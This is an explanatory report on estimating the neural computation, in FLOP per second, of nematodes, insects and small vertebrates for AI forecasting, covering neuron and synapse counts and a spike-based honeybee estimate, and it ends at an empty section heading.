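# Neural computation per second of nematodes, insects and small vertebrates

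## What a FLOP-per-second figure for an animal means

Estimates of neural computation express what an animal's nervous system does in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), a unit engineers use for computers. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra assumed about 10,000 FLOP/s for a nematode, a kind of small worm, and about 10^15 for a human brain, which is about 100 billion times as much. She wanted to forecast when anyone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would remake the economy. She needed a figure for nematodes because one of her reference points was all the computation that nervous systems have done since animals first had neurons.

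### Neurons, synapses and the unit

A neuron is a cell specialized for sending and receiving signals. Pumps in its membrane keep charged atoms such as sodium and potassium at different concentrations inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Branches called dendrites receive signals from other cells, which push the voltage up or down. In a typical neuron, once the voltage passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charge flows in, and an all-or-none electrical pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down a long fiber, the axon. The axon ends in synapses, which are its contacts with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse can trigger the release of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and changes the voltage of the next cell. Modelers represent the size of that change with a single number, the synaptic weight,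 which shifts with experience.

Some neurons signal without spikes. They use graded potentials, which are voltages that vary continuously and directly drive transmitter release, so there are no spikes to count. Gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between two cells, carry signals without a chemical transmitter. Most estimates for the human brain start from spikes, and that approach can be wrong for a small animal.

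A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is a rate, easily confused with FLOP, which is a total. A nematode at 10,000 FLOP/s would perform about 860 million FLOP in a day.

A figure in FLOP/s expresses a nervous system's electrical and chemical activity as floating-point arithmetic, which the nervous system doesn't actually perform. The figure therefore depends on which processes the modeler chooses to count and in how much detail. For one spike arriving at one synapse, the simplest version in Carlsmith's (2020) *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* counts one FLOP, for adding the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith also cites an estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar that counts 40 FLOP for the way the synapse's effect rises and fades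 over about 20 milliseconds. The precision needed for each operation is also uncertain. A standard FLOP works on 32-bit numbers, but one study that Carlsmith cites found a minimum of 4.7 bits of information at a synapse, and he guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough.

According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer". The paper reports that published estimates for the human brain range from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s. It adds that the figure rises by orders of magnitude once one includes the processing in dendrites that comes before a spike, and then slower chemical processes and the activity of non-neuronal cells. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) raises a related worry that counting an artificial mind's basic operations only helps someone who already has a sense of what different numbers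 mean.

### Enough to do the same job

Joseph Carlsmith, also writing for Open Philanthropy, asked instead how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does. He calls a program that can do this a task-functional model, "a computational model that replicates a generic human brain's task-performance". A task is a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing code that solves it within an hour. If a task requires a body as well as a brain, he counts only the brain's share of the work. He leaves aside whether the model would be conscious. The computer can work differently from a brain, and the definition doesn't assume that the brain performs anything like FLOPs.

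On this definition, 10,000 FLOP/s for a nematode means that a computer of that speed, with the right program, could take in what the worm's sensory cells take in and drive its muscles as its neurons do. That claim can be true or false, but nobody has the program needed to test it directly. The best-studied nematode, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. Even so, Carlsmith noted in 2020 that no one had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models that reproduce specific worm behaviors, which is progress but falls well short of simulating the whole animal. For now, the worm's figure has to rest on indirect estimates, as the human one does.

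The definition concerns how much computation is enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the exercise to planning a brick bridge when the only example is an old bridge across the same river. Counting the old bridge's bricks would show how many are enough, but not how few a better design would need. The brain may likewise be an inefficient way of doing what it does. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources, in which case data about the brain would be more informative about the minimum. Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

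He also declines to call his figure the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain. No single number of bricks is equivalent to a steel bridge until someone says what the comparison is for, and the same is true of FLOP/s and a brain. A person might want the speed a computer needs to match the brain by any method, by brain-like methods, or with a program that engineers could realistically find. These speeds could be very different.

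A working program that runs on a given number of FLOP/s would prove that number is enough, but failed attempts don't prove it is too small, because the programmers may have missed the right program. The lack of a convincing simulated worm is therefore weak evidence that worms need more than 10,000 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues describe brain models in general as severely short of data, which would explain the failure just as well.

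A computer also needs more than FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes that it has enough memory and can move data around adequately, but for simulating many nematodes, memory can be the tighter limit. A V100, a graphics processor that cost around $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, which by simple division would match the computation of ten billion nematodes. At roughly 7,500 synapses per worm, ten billion separate worms would have 7.5 × 10^13 synaptic weights, far more than the card's memory can hold.

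### Copying the biology, and the limits of physics

Reproducing a nervous system in full biophysical detail usually takes far more computation than matching its outputs. Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing what goes on inside. An "emulation" gets the same outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a language model trained on one person's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. Carlsmith's standard concerns only outputs, but they have to be right over the full range of tasks, so the diary model would fail it.

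The computation an emulation needs depends almost entirely on its level of detail. Carlsmith reports Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for the human brain, which range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for the random behavior of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the necessary level lay between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18 FLOP/s, and the brain's metabolic chemistry, at 10^25 FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that people who attend such a workshop are hardly a random sample. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the question of which biological details a faithful emulation needs unresolved, and they list gap junctions among the doubtful cases.

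Under Carlsmith's definition, most of this detail adds nothing to the figure. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect performance only through the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that reproduces those signals can omit or summarize the chemistry behind them. How much chemistry a model needs to get the signals right is an empirical question, and people who agree on the definition can still disagree about the FLOP-per-second figure by several orders of magnitude.

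Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith's shorter summary of his own work, uses this to estimate that an idealized computer running on the brain's roughly 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 standard FLOP/s. A real brain could fall short of that by many orders of magnitude. The figure is also not quite a strict upper bound on the FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain, because the brain's operations need not resemble standard FLOP and, in theory, even very complex computations can require few erasures.

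### Carlsmith's four methods and the human range

Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's performance. In the mechanistic method, he adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's signaling in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose function artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up the FLOP/s those systems use to the whole brain. In the limit method, he tries to set an upper bound on the FLOP/s required, using the brain's energy use and Landauer's principle. The communication method uses the rate at which the brain moves information to estimate how much computation could usefully accompany it.

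Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method, which at its core multiplies the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second by the FLOP needed to process each one. The human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and on his reading of the evidence each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s at 1 to 100 FLOP per arrival. Computing when each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of about 10^11 neurons, which gives the same range. He thought learning would plausibly fit within that range too, though he was much less sure. His best guess was that the brain's other signaling mechanisms, including gap junctions, don't add enough to change the total meaningfully.

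The other methods agree with this only loosely. Hans Moravec's estimate for the retina, which assumes that the retina only detects edges and motion, scales up to between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells scale up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. A communication estimate from the research group AI Impacts is 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith hadn't vetted it. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

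These estimates are rough. Carlsmith describes his as back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the experts he happened to interview may have leaned toward lower figures. His main range alone spans a factor of 10,000, even after a long investigation and conversations with more than 30 experts. Cotra covers the nematode in half a sentence and a footnote, which cites an estimate of about 7,500 synapses for *C. elegans*, and she says she has not looked into her evolutionary inputs very thoroughly.

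### Small animals and the evolution anchor

The evolution anchor is the total computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history, which Cotra used as one reference point for the computation needed to train an advanced AI. She multiplied the length of that history by the rate of computation at a typical moment. Small animals matter to this rate because there are so many of them. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive at any one time run from about 10^20 to 10^22. Taking 10^21 worms at 10^4 FLOP/s each, Cotra got 10^25 FLOP/s for nematodes alone. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each come to slightly less, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and for nearly all of evolutionary history there were no people. She therefore treated the average ancestor as something like a nematode, which gave a total of about 10^41 FLOP. If the figure for one worm is ten times too low, that total is also ten times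 too low, but an error in the human figure wouldn't change it because the calculation doesn't use that figure.

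## Counting neurons and synapses, from worms to mice

Most FLOP/s figures for animals, including Cotra's for the nematode, start from a count of neurons or synapses, so an error in the count also affects the result. Biologists have two main ways of counting. They can cut a brain into thin slices, image the slices with an electron microscope and trace every cell to produce a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them. Or they can dissolve the brain and count the cell nuclei left in the liquid, which is much quicker but gives no information about synapses.

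### Tracing cells and counting nuclei

To make a connectome, researchers preserve a dead animal's brain with chemicals, cut it into sections that are often only tens of nanometers thick, and image them. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on larval zebrafish cost roughly $100 per neuron.

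In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of one adult female fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*. They found 139,255 neurons with 54.5 million synapses between them, and estimate that proofreading the map took about 33 person-years. Proofreaders changed very little when they rechecked 826 of the neurons. An earlier release of the same map had 127,978 neurons, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, and most of the neurons missing from it were light-sensing cells from the eyes.

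Biologists call the other method isotropic fractionation. A neuron normally has one nucleus, so the number of nuclei gives the number of cells. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, credits the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel with developing it in 2005. Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, used it on fruit flies and three species of mosquito. They stained all the nuclei with a dye and the neurons' nuclei with an antibody, softened the brains in hot detergent and ground them with a pestle, which breaks the cells open but leaves the nuclei whole. They put ten microliters of the liquid into a chamber marked with a grid, counted the nuclei in five squares and scaled up. Pooling three fly brains per sample, instead of using single brains, reduced the standard deviation from about 25% of the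 mean to about 8%.

Raji and Potter's average for the fruit fly was 199,380 neurons, 43% more than the connectome has. Differences between individual flies probably don't explain this, because the numbers of each cell type in the connectome largely matched those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. Most of the disagreement is in the central brain. Raji and Potter counted about 101,000 neurons there, while the connectome has about 32,000 that lie wholly inside it, plus roughly 2,000 that start there and extend elsewhere. The two figures are closer for the optic lobes, which process vision, at about 107,000 and 78,000.

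The connectome is more likely to be right than Raji and Potter's count. The connectome puts about two-thirds of the cells in the optic lobes, and Raji and Potter put about half there. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, cite a reconstruction of the nuclei in a fly brain that puts the share at 68%. Nucleus counting has a better record in mammals, where *All brains are made of this* reports that it agrees with the older method of counting cells in sections.

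### The counts

For most vertebrates the available figures are rounder. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives about 100,000 neurons for a zebrafish larva and 70 million for a mouse. The neuroscientist Wulfila Gronenberg estimated the ant figure from a density of 400,000 cells per milligram in a desert harvester ant. Two separate counts exist for the honeybee. Witthöft (1967), in *Absolute Anzahl und Verteilung der Zellen im Hirn der Honigbiene*, counted nuclei in sections, and Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera suggests ant brains diverge*, dissolved the brains to count their cells.

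| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Source and date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode (*C. elegans*) | 302 | 6,200 to 7,500 | 21 to 25 | Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025; Cotra, 2020 | Traced; synapse totals vary |
| Fruit fly, first larval stage | 3,000 | 500,000 | about 170 | Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024 | Connectome, rounded |
| Fruit fly, adult | 139,255 | 54.5 million | about 390 | Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024 | Connectome |
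| Harvester ant | about 90,000 brain cells | no count | unknown | Stolte, 2021 | Estimate from cell density |
| Honeybee, worker | 613,000 to 851,000 brain cells | no count | unknown | Godfrey and colleagues, 2021; Witthöft, 1967 | Counted nuclei |
| Zebrafish, larva | about 100,000 | not yet counted | unknown | Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | Round figure |
| Small adult fish | no figure | no figure | unknown | Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025, cover only the larva | None |
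| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per mm³ | about 3,000 to 4,400 | Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | Round figure; synapses from a sample of cortex |

Synapses per neuron rise more than a hundredfold from the worm to the mouse, so multiplying an animal's neuron count by a distant species' ratio is not a safe way to estimate its synapses. In one cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, software detected 523 million synapses among about 120,000 neurons, or about 4,400 per neuron. At that density, the whole brain, which is 420 to 460 cubic millimeters, would hold about 2 × 10^11 synapses, or roughly 3,000 per neuron. But the sample is less than a four-hundredth of the brain, and other regions may differ a lot from cortex.

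Estimates of the zebrafish larva's synapse count depend heavily on the synapse density assumed. Researchers have imaged several whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses, but they were still proofreading the results in 2025. Until a count is available, one can multiply the brain's volume, 0.08 cubic millimeters, by another animal's synapse density. At the density of mouse cortex, the larva would have about 40 million synapses. The fly has 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometer of synapse-rich tissue, and at that density the larva would have nearly 600 million. The lower figure might be closer because fish, like mice, are vertebrates, but the larva is also tiny, and small brains may pack their synapses more tightly.

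A larval fish's neuron count is also a poor estimate of an adult's. A fruit fly has about 3,000 neurons in its first larval stage and about 140,000 as an adult. Fish develop differently, so the same ratio needn't apply, but 100,000 neurons is probably too low for a typical small fish, perhaps by a lot.

### The honeybee's million neurons and billion synapses

People who forecast AI have taken a particular interest in the honeybee. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* compares how well bees and machine-learning models classify images after a few examples, which requires an estimate of how much computation a bee's brain does. Such estimates usually start from a million neurons and a billion synapses per bee. The neuron figure is based on actual counts, with some rounding up, but the synapse figure apparently isn't.

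Witthöft cut bee brains into sections six micrometers thick, drew the nuclei on paper at 1,120 times their size and counted them. He counted half of one worker brain and half of one drone brain and doubled the results, which gave 851,458 cells for the worker and 1,209,681 for the drone. He put the error at 15%, mostly because a nucleus split between two sections can be counted twice. Slightly more than 5% of the cells were glia, which support neurons. Subtracting them leaves about 810,000 neurons for a worker, the figure in *Arthropod spatial cognition* by Pfeffer and Wolf (2020).

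Some later figures are higher. BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in brain* lists about 960,000, from a 2001 review by Menzel and Giurfa, and Giurfa (2025), in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, writes "roughly one million neurons". It isn't clear where the extra 150,000 came from. A newer measurement is lower. Godfrey and colleagues got about 613,000 cells from dissolved brains, with a standard deviation of 128,000. Their lower figure is more surprising because they counted more tissue. According to *Data accompanying manuscript* (2021), their dissections included the retinas and the subesophageal ganglion, a cluster of neurons below the main brain. Witthöft's table of regions lists neither. If about 5% of Godfrey's cells were also glia, a million neurons is too high by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

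Nobody appears to have counted a honeybee's synapses. *GPT-175bee*, a tongue-in-cheek post that measures language models in bees, arrives at about a billion. It multiplies roughly 140,000 neurons in the mushroom bodies, the bee's main centers for learning and memory, by 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure for the human brain, to get 980 million. This may be where the billion came from, but the estimate has two serious problems. The synapse ratio comes from a brain with very different neurons, and the neuron count seems to leave out half of the mushroom bodies as well as the rest of the brain. The 140,000 is adjusted from 170,000, which looks like Witthöft's count for one side of the brain. He found 169,744 mushroom-body cells on one side and 339,488 altogether.

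The fruit fly, also an insect, gives a better basis for a guess. At the fly's 390 synapses per neuron, a bee with 580,000 neurons would have about 230 million synapses. Calculating from brain volume gives a much higher number. Polilov and Makarova (2020), in *Constant neuropilar ratio in the insect brain*, measured 37 insect species and found that the volumes of neuropil, the synapse-rich tissue, and the surrounding layer of cell bodies were always in a ratio of about 3 to 2. The bee's brain is about one cubic millimeter, so it would have about 0.6 cubic millimeters of neuropil, which would hold 4.4 billion synapses at the fly's density. A billion is a reasonable guess because it lies between these two estimates, but it could be wrong by a factor of about four in either direction.

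### What counts as a synapse, and which neurons to include

Published synapse counts differ partly because papers define a synapse differently. A release site usually faces one receiving neuron in mammals but several in insects. Dorkenwald and colleagues count each pairing of a release site with a receiving site as a separate synapse, so a release site with four partners adds four to the total. Counting release sites instead would give a smaller number for the same brain. Counting pairs makes sense for estimating computation, because each receiving neuron has to respond to the signal, but it makes a "synapse" in the fly a slightly different unit from one in the mouse. Worms also have release sites with several partners, which may partly explain why their totals vary. Dorkenwald and colleagues round the worm's synapse count to 10^4, well above the 6,200 that Zanichelli and colleagues give.

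Automatic detection adds a larger uncertainty. Software found about 130 million synapses in the fly's brain, but only 54.5 million join two neurons that proofreaders had traced. About 94% of the release sites belong to a traced neuron, but only 45% of the receiving sites do, because most receiving sites sit on fine twigs that nobody has reattached to their parent cells. Most of the other 75 million synapses are presumably real, although some must be false detections. Counting all 130 million would give the fly about 930 synapses per neuron rather than 390. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the software misses real synapses more often than it detects false ones, so even 130 million may be low.

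Researchers who study the wiring usually discard the weakest connections to remove false ones. Dorkenwald and colleagues treat two neurons as connected only if at least five synapses join them, which leaves 2.7 million connections among 134,181 neurons and excludes about 5,000 neurons. *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology* repeats a claim by the software's developers that connections are about 95% accurate with this filter. A companion study of the optic lobes used a threshold of two synapses. A model built only from strong connections therefore has fewer synapses than the brain it copies.

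The fly's total of 54.5 million synapses leaves out gap junctions because the images weren't sharp enough to show them. Dorkenwald and colleagues expect that finding them will take a new set of images at higher resolution. Better proofreading can't add them, which matters to modelers who think these electrical connections account for much of the computation in small animals.

The worm's 302 neurons are its whole nervous system, but most of the other figures are for brains alone. This makes little difference for the fly, because neurons that lie entirely within the brain make up about three-quarters of the adult's nervous system. That share implies a total of about 158,000 neurons, 13% more than the brain count. In the worm, such neurons are only 8 to 15% of the total, or roughly 25 to 45 cells, so comparing brain with brain would widen the gap between worm and fly about tenfold. An estimate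 of all neural computation should use the whole nervous system, since neurons outside the brain also compute.

### How typical the studied species are

Biologists chose most of these species because they are convenient to study. An estimate for a whole group should be based on a typical member, with each species weighted by its number of individuals, and the best-studied species may not be close to typical.

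Cotra's calculation treats every nematode as if it were *C. elegans*. Anatomists have found almost the same number of neurons in *Ascaris*, a parasite of pigs that grows to tens of centimeters, which suggests that a nematode's neuron count doesn't depend much on its size. But most nematodes live in soil or on the sea floor, and two species are a small sample of a very diverse group. Even if neuron counts are similar across species, synapse counts might differ. The error would be manageable if a typical nematode had 150 or 600 neurons, but more worrying if some very abundant group had a quite different nervous system.

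Insects vary far more. Pfeffer and Wolf give a usual range of about 100,000 to 1,000,000 brain cells, with 340,000 neurons in the housefly and 1,200,000 in a cockroach. The smallest insects have about 10,000 cells or fewer, and one wasp species has only 215 brain neurons with nuclei. Counting nuclei badly understates how many neurons these wasps have, because most of their neurons lose their nuclei as the wasps mature but keep working. Despite their small brains, the tiniest wasps can fly, mate and find hosts for their eggs.

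Estimating how many insects are that small is difficult because the published counts are for species, and don't show how many individual insects have 10,000 neurons and how many have 200,000. Small species are often very numerous, so the average insect could have far fewer neurons than a fruit fly, possibly a tenth as many. Counts seem to be stable among some close relatives. Raji and Potter found between 218,000 and 226,000 neurons in each of three mosquito species, from two branches that split about 120 million years ago. Even if their method overcounts, it probably does so to a similar degree in each species. Ants, however, have far fewer brain cells than their bee and wasp relatives, probably because ant workers don't fly.

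Counts can also differ between individuals of the same species. In *Centris pallida*, a solitary desert bee, Barrett and Godfrey counted an average of 1.44 million cells in females and 0.89 million in males, and the highest individual count was 2.4 times the lowest. Some of that variation may be measurement error, but the difference between the sexes is too consistent to dismiss. Witthöft counted only one brain for each type of honeybee, and the fly's connectome covers only one brain, so neither can show this kind of variation between individuals.

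### The error in each count, as a factor

Neuron counts for the studied species are mostly accurate to within a factor of 1.5. The worm's count of 302 is effectively exact. The two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 for the adult fly, as do the two honeybee counts. The gap could be as large as a factor of 3 for the fly larva, because an earlier study that Raji and Potter cite found about 9,000 cells in the brain at the same stage, although some of those cells won't be neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues give round numbers without ranges for the zebrafish larva and the mouse, and a factor of 1.5 seems a fair allowance for both. The ant's count depends on an estimated density and brain mass, so it needs a larger allowance, a factor of about 2.

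Synapse counts are less certain than neuron counts. The worm's totals differ by a factor of 1.6, from 6,200 to 10,000, and the adult fly's by a factor of 2.4, depending on how one treats the unattached twigs. The fly larva's count probably has a similar error. The mouse estimate could be off by a factor of 2 because it extrapolates from a sample of cortex to the whole brain. The honeybee and the zebrafish larva have no synapse counts, so their estimates could each be off by a factor of about 4 in either direction, and the ant's by at least as much.

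For a whole group of animals, the choice of representative species usually matters more than any of this. Using the fruit fly for all insects could overstate the typical neuron count by a factor of ten, and using a fish larva for adult fish could understate it by a factor of ten or more. For nematodes, a margin of error of a factor of 2 or 3 is probably enough if *C. elegans* and *Ascaris* aren't unusual.

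## Estimating from spikes: the honeybee example

A count of neurons and synapses gives a figure in FLOP/s only after someone has also estimated how often the neurons fire and how much arithmetic it takes to model them. Eleni Shor, who wrote *How does bee learning compare with machine learning* as an Open Philanthropy intern, did this for the honeybee, using the method that Carlsmith had used for the human brain. The spike-based estimate has one term for synapses and one for neurons:

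FLOP/s = (synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike through a synapse) + (neurons × firing-decision cost)

The synapse term covers the effect of each arriving spike on the receiving cell. The firing-decision FLOP/s are those needed to work out when a single neuron fires. "Spikes per second" means the number that arrive at an average synapse. This equals the average neuron's firing rate only if fast-firing neurons have no more output synapses than slow ones.

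Carlsmith's full formula also has terms for learning and other kinds of signaling, which Shor leaves out. For learning, three of the experts Carlsmith spoke to favored estimates in the range of the computation needed to train an artificial network by gradient descent, which is roughly twice as much as running the network without learning.

### Where the human parameters come from

Carlsmith assumes that an average synapse in the human brain receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Recordings from living brains usually show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times per second, and the experts he consulted tended to assume 1 to 10. But electrode recordings may over-represent the most active cells. One estimate is that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that researchers could overlook them.

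He therefore gave most weight to energy. Every spike uses some, so the brain's energy supply limits how many spikes it can produce. In 2003, the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used this limit to calculate an average of 0.16 spikes per second for neurons in the cortex. He got 0.94 with assumptions that all tend to understate the energy each spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed far higher rates, such as the 100 spikes per second that Nick Bostrom used in 1998.

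The range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through a synapse starts at 1 because adding the synapse's weight takes one operation. The upper end is a round number that covers Sarpeshkar's 40 FLOP and leaves room for things Carlsmith might have missed, such as complicated uses of the randomness in transmitter release. Adam Marblestone, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, told him that a model can't ignore how a synapse's effect rises and fades, because incoming spikes have to coincide to add up properly. However, many simple neuron models handle the fading once for the whole cell, by letting its voltage leak away, so those FLOP count toward the firing decision rather than each synapse.

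Both ends of the range depend on the assumption that a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, which Carlsmith says could raise the total by a few orders of magnitude.

Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for firing decisions. The low figure comes from artificial neural networks, where a unit often just outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. That takes about one FLOP, or 100 FLOP/s if done every 10 milliseconds. The high figure comes from the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which computes a neuron's voltage from the currents through its ion channels. It needs about 120 FLOP for each tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s. A simpler spiking model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, or 13,000 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith considers it a decent default.

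Firing decisions can take a lot of computation, although each cell has thousands of synapses, because a model has to keep checking whether a neuron fires even when it doesn't. With a thousand checks per second and 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, there are 1,000 to 10,000 checks for every spike. A human neuron has about 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the number of checks per spike roughly offsets the number of synapses.

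Most of these checks may be avoidable. Sarpeshkar appears to count 1,200 FLOP only when a neuron spikes, which at 0.3 spikes per second comes to 360 FLOP/s per neuron. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a model could collect inputs over many time-steps and compute all the spikes for that period at once.

### The honeybee with human parameters

Shor uses a million neurons and a billion synapses, and credits both figures to Menzel and Giurfa's 2001 review. If she is right about the source, the synapse figure can't have come from the later calculation in *GPT-175bee*.

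For the other parameters, she picks values near the middle of Carlsmith's ranges on a logarithmic scale: 0.3 spikes per second, 10 FLOP per spike through a synapse and 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron. The synapses need 10^9 × 0.3 × 10 = 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s, and the firing decisions need 10^6 × 10^4 = 10^10 FLOP/s. The total is 1.3 × 10^10, or 13 billion FLOP/s.

With every parameter at the low end of its range, synapses and firing decisions each need 10^8 FLOP/s, for a total of 2 × 10^8. With every parameter at the high end, synapses need 10^11 and firing decisions 10^12, for a total of 1.1 × 10^12, about 5,500 times the low total. Both totals are unlikely, because all three parameters would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the compute for firing decisions alone could change the total substantially. At 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron and Shor's middle values for everything else, the total would be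 about 10^12 FLOP/s.

Errors in the neuron and synapse counts matter much less. Shor's middle values give 6.5 × 10^9 FLOP/s with 580,000 neurons and 230 million synapses, the lowest figures discussed earlier, and 2.1 × 10^10 FLOP/s with 810,000 neurons and 4.4 billion synapses. Both are within about a factor of two of her estimate.

### How fast insect neurons fire

Shor assumes that bee neurons have the same parameters as human ones because their basic anatomy seems broadly similar. She notes that she has no background in neuroscience and is very unsure whether the assumption is reasonable. Carl Shulman pointed out that smaller animals tend to perceive events at a finer time scale, which suggests that a bee's synapses might receive spikes at a higher rate than a human's.

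Some expert opinion supports using human values for the computation per spike and per firing decision. Two experts told Carlsmith that evolution probably built large brains by recombining simple components, and that human neurons don't look very different from those of much simpler animals. Erik De Schutter, another expert he consulted, stressed that evolution works by adding complexity. Even if the cells are alike, their firing rates could differ a lot, because the rate also depends on how a brain uses its neurons.

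The best evidence for low firing rates in insects comes from the mushroom bodies, whose principal neurons, the Kenyon cells, make up about a third of the bee's neurons. *Ensemble Response in Mushroom Body Output Neurons of the Honey Bee* (Strube-Bloss, Herrera-Valdez and Smith, 2012) reports that Kenyon cells are mostly silent at rest. They fire only when several inputs arrive together, and inhibition from other neurons quickly silences them. Recordings cited in *Insect Bio-inspired Neural Network Provides New Evidence on How Simple Feature Detectors* show only about 5% of Kenyon cells active in the part of the bee's mushroom body that receives odor signals. *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors in a model of the Drosophila mushroom* gives a similar figure for the fruit fly, about 5 to 10%.

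The cells that do respond fire only briefly. *Cellular Adaptation Facilitates Sparse and Reliable Coding in Sensory Pathways* reports measurements of calcium, which rises when neurons are active, in the Kenyon cells of bees given odors lasting between half a second and three seconds. The cells showed the same brief response at the start of the odor each time. Blocking inhibition with a drug didn't change the timing of the response, so the cells probably stop responding because of their own properties.

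So few active cells can be enough for learning. In *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles*, researchers gave fruit flies a heat-sensitive ion channel in some of their Kenyon cells, so that warming the flies activated those cells. They then paired the warmth with electric shocks. Flies with the channel in an average of 116 cells learned to change their temperature preference, but flies with it in an average of 76 did not.

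It is less certain that Kenyon cells are this quiet when a bee uses its eyes. *Visual learning in a virtual reality environment upregulates immediate early gene expression* (2022) suggests that sparse activity may also be typical of visual learning. But the simulated bees in the neural-network model mentioned above recognized visual patterns with about half of their Kenyon cells active. That high fraction resulted from how the modelers wired the cells, so it is only weak evidence about real bees.

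Neurons on either side of the Kenyon cells fire much faster. Strube-Bloss and colleagues recorded from 111 projection neurons, which carry odor signals from the antennal lobe to the mushroom body, and 75 extrinsic neurons, which carry the mushroom body's output. The most common firing rate was about 24 spikes per second for the projection neurons and 28 for the extrinsic neurons. These rates are 24 and 28 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but they aren't long-run averages. The researchers calculated rates from the gaps between spikes, including during three-second puffs of odor, and took the peak of the distribution. Their electrodes may also have missed quieter cells, as in recordings from mammals.

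Firing rates also change with what the animal is doing. In *Neural Correlates of Social Behavior in Mushroom Body Extrinsic Neurons*, Paffhausen, Fuchs and colleagues (2020) recorded from a bee moving freely in a small colony and found that its extrinsic neurons changed their rates around social contacts. According to *Persistence of Morning Anticipation Behavior and High Amplitude Morning Startle Response*, certain clock neurons in the fruit fly fire spontaneously at all times of day, but faster in the morning.

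Motor neurons can be quiet for long periods. One motor neuron in the fly drives a muscle that powers the wing's downstroke, and also takes part in courtship song and grooming. *Drosophila carrying epilepsy-associated variants in the vitamin B6 metabolism gene PNPO* reports that in healthy tethered flies this neuron fired only occasionally, in connection with grooming. Its average rate would presumably be higher in a fly that spends more of the day flying. The firing rate of one kind of neuron during one activity is therefore a poor guide to the average rate of the whole brain over a day.

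### The honeybee with measured rates

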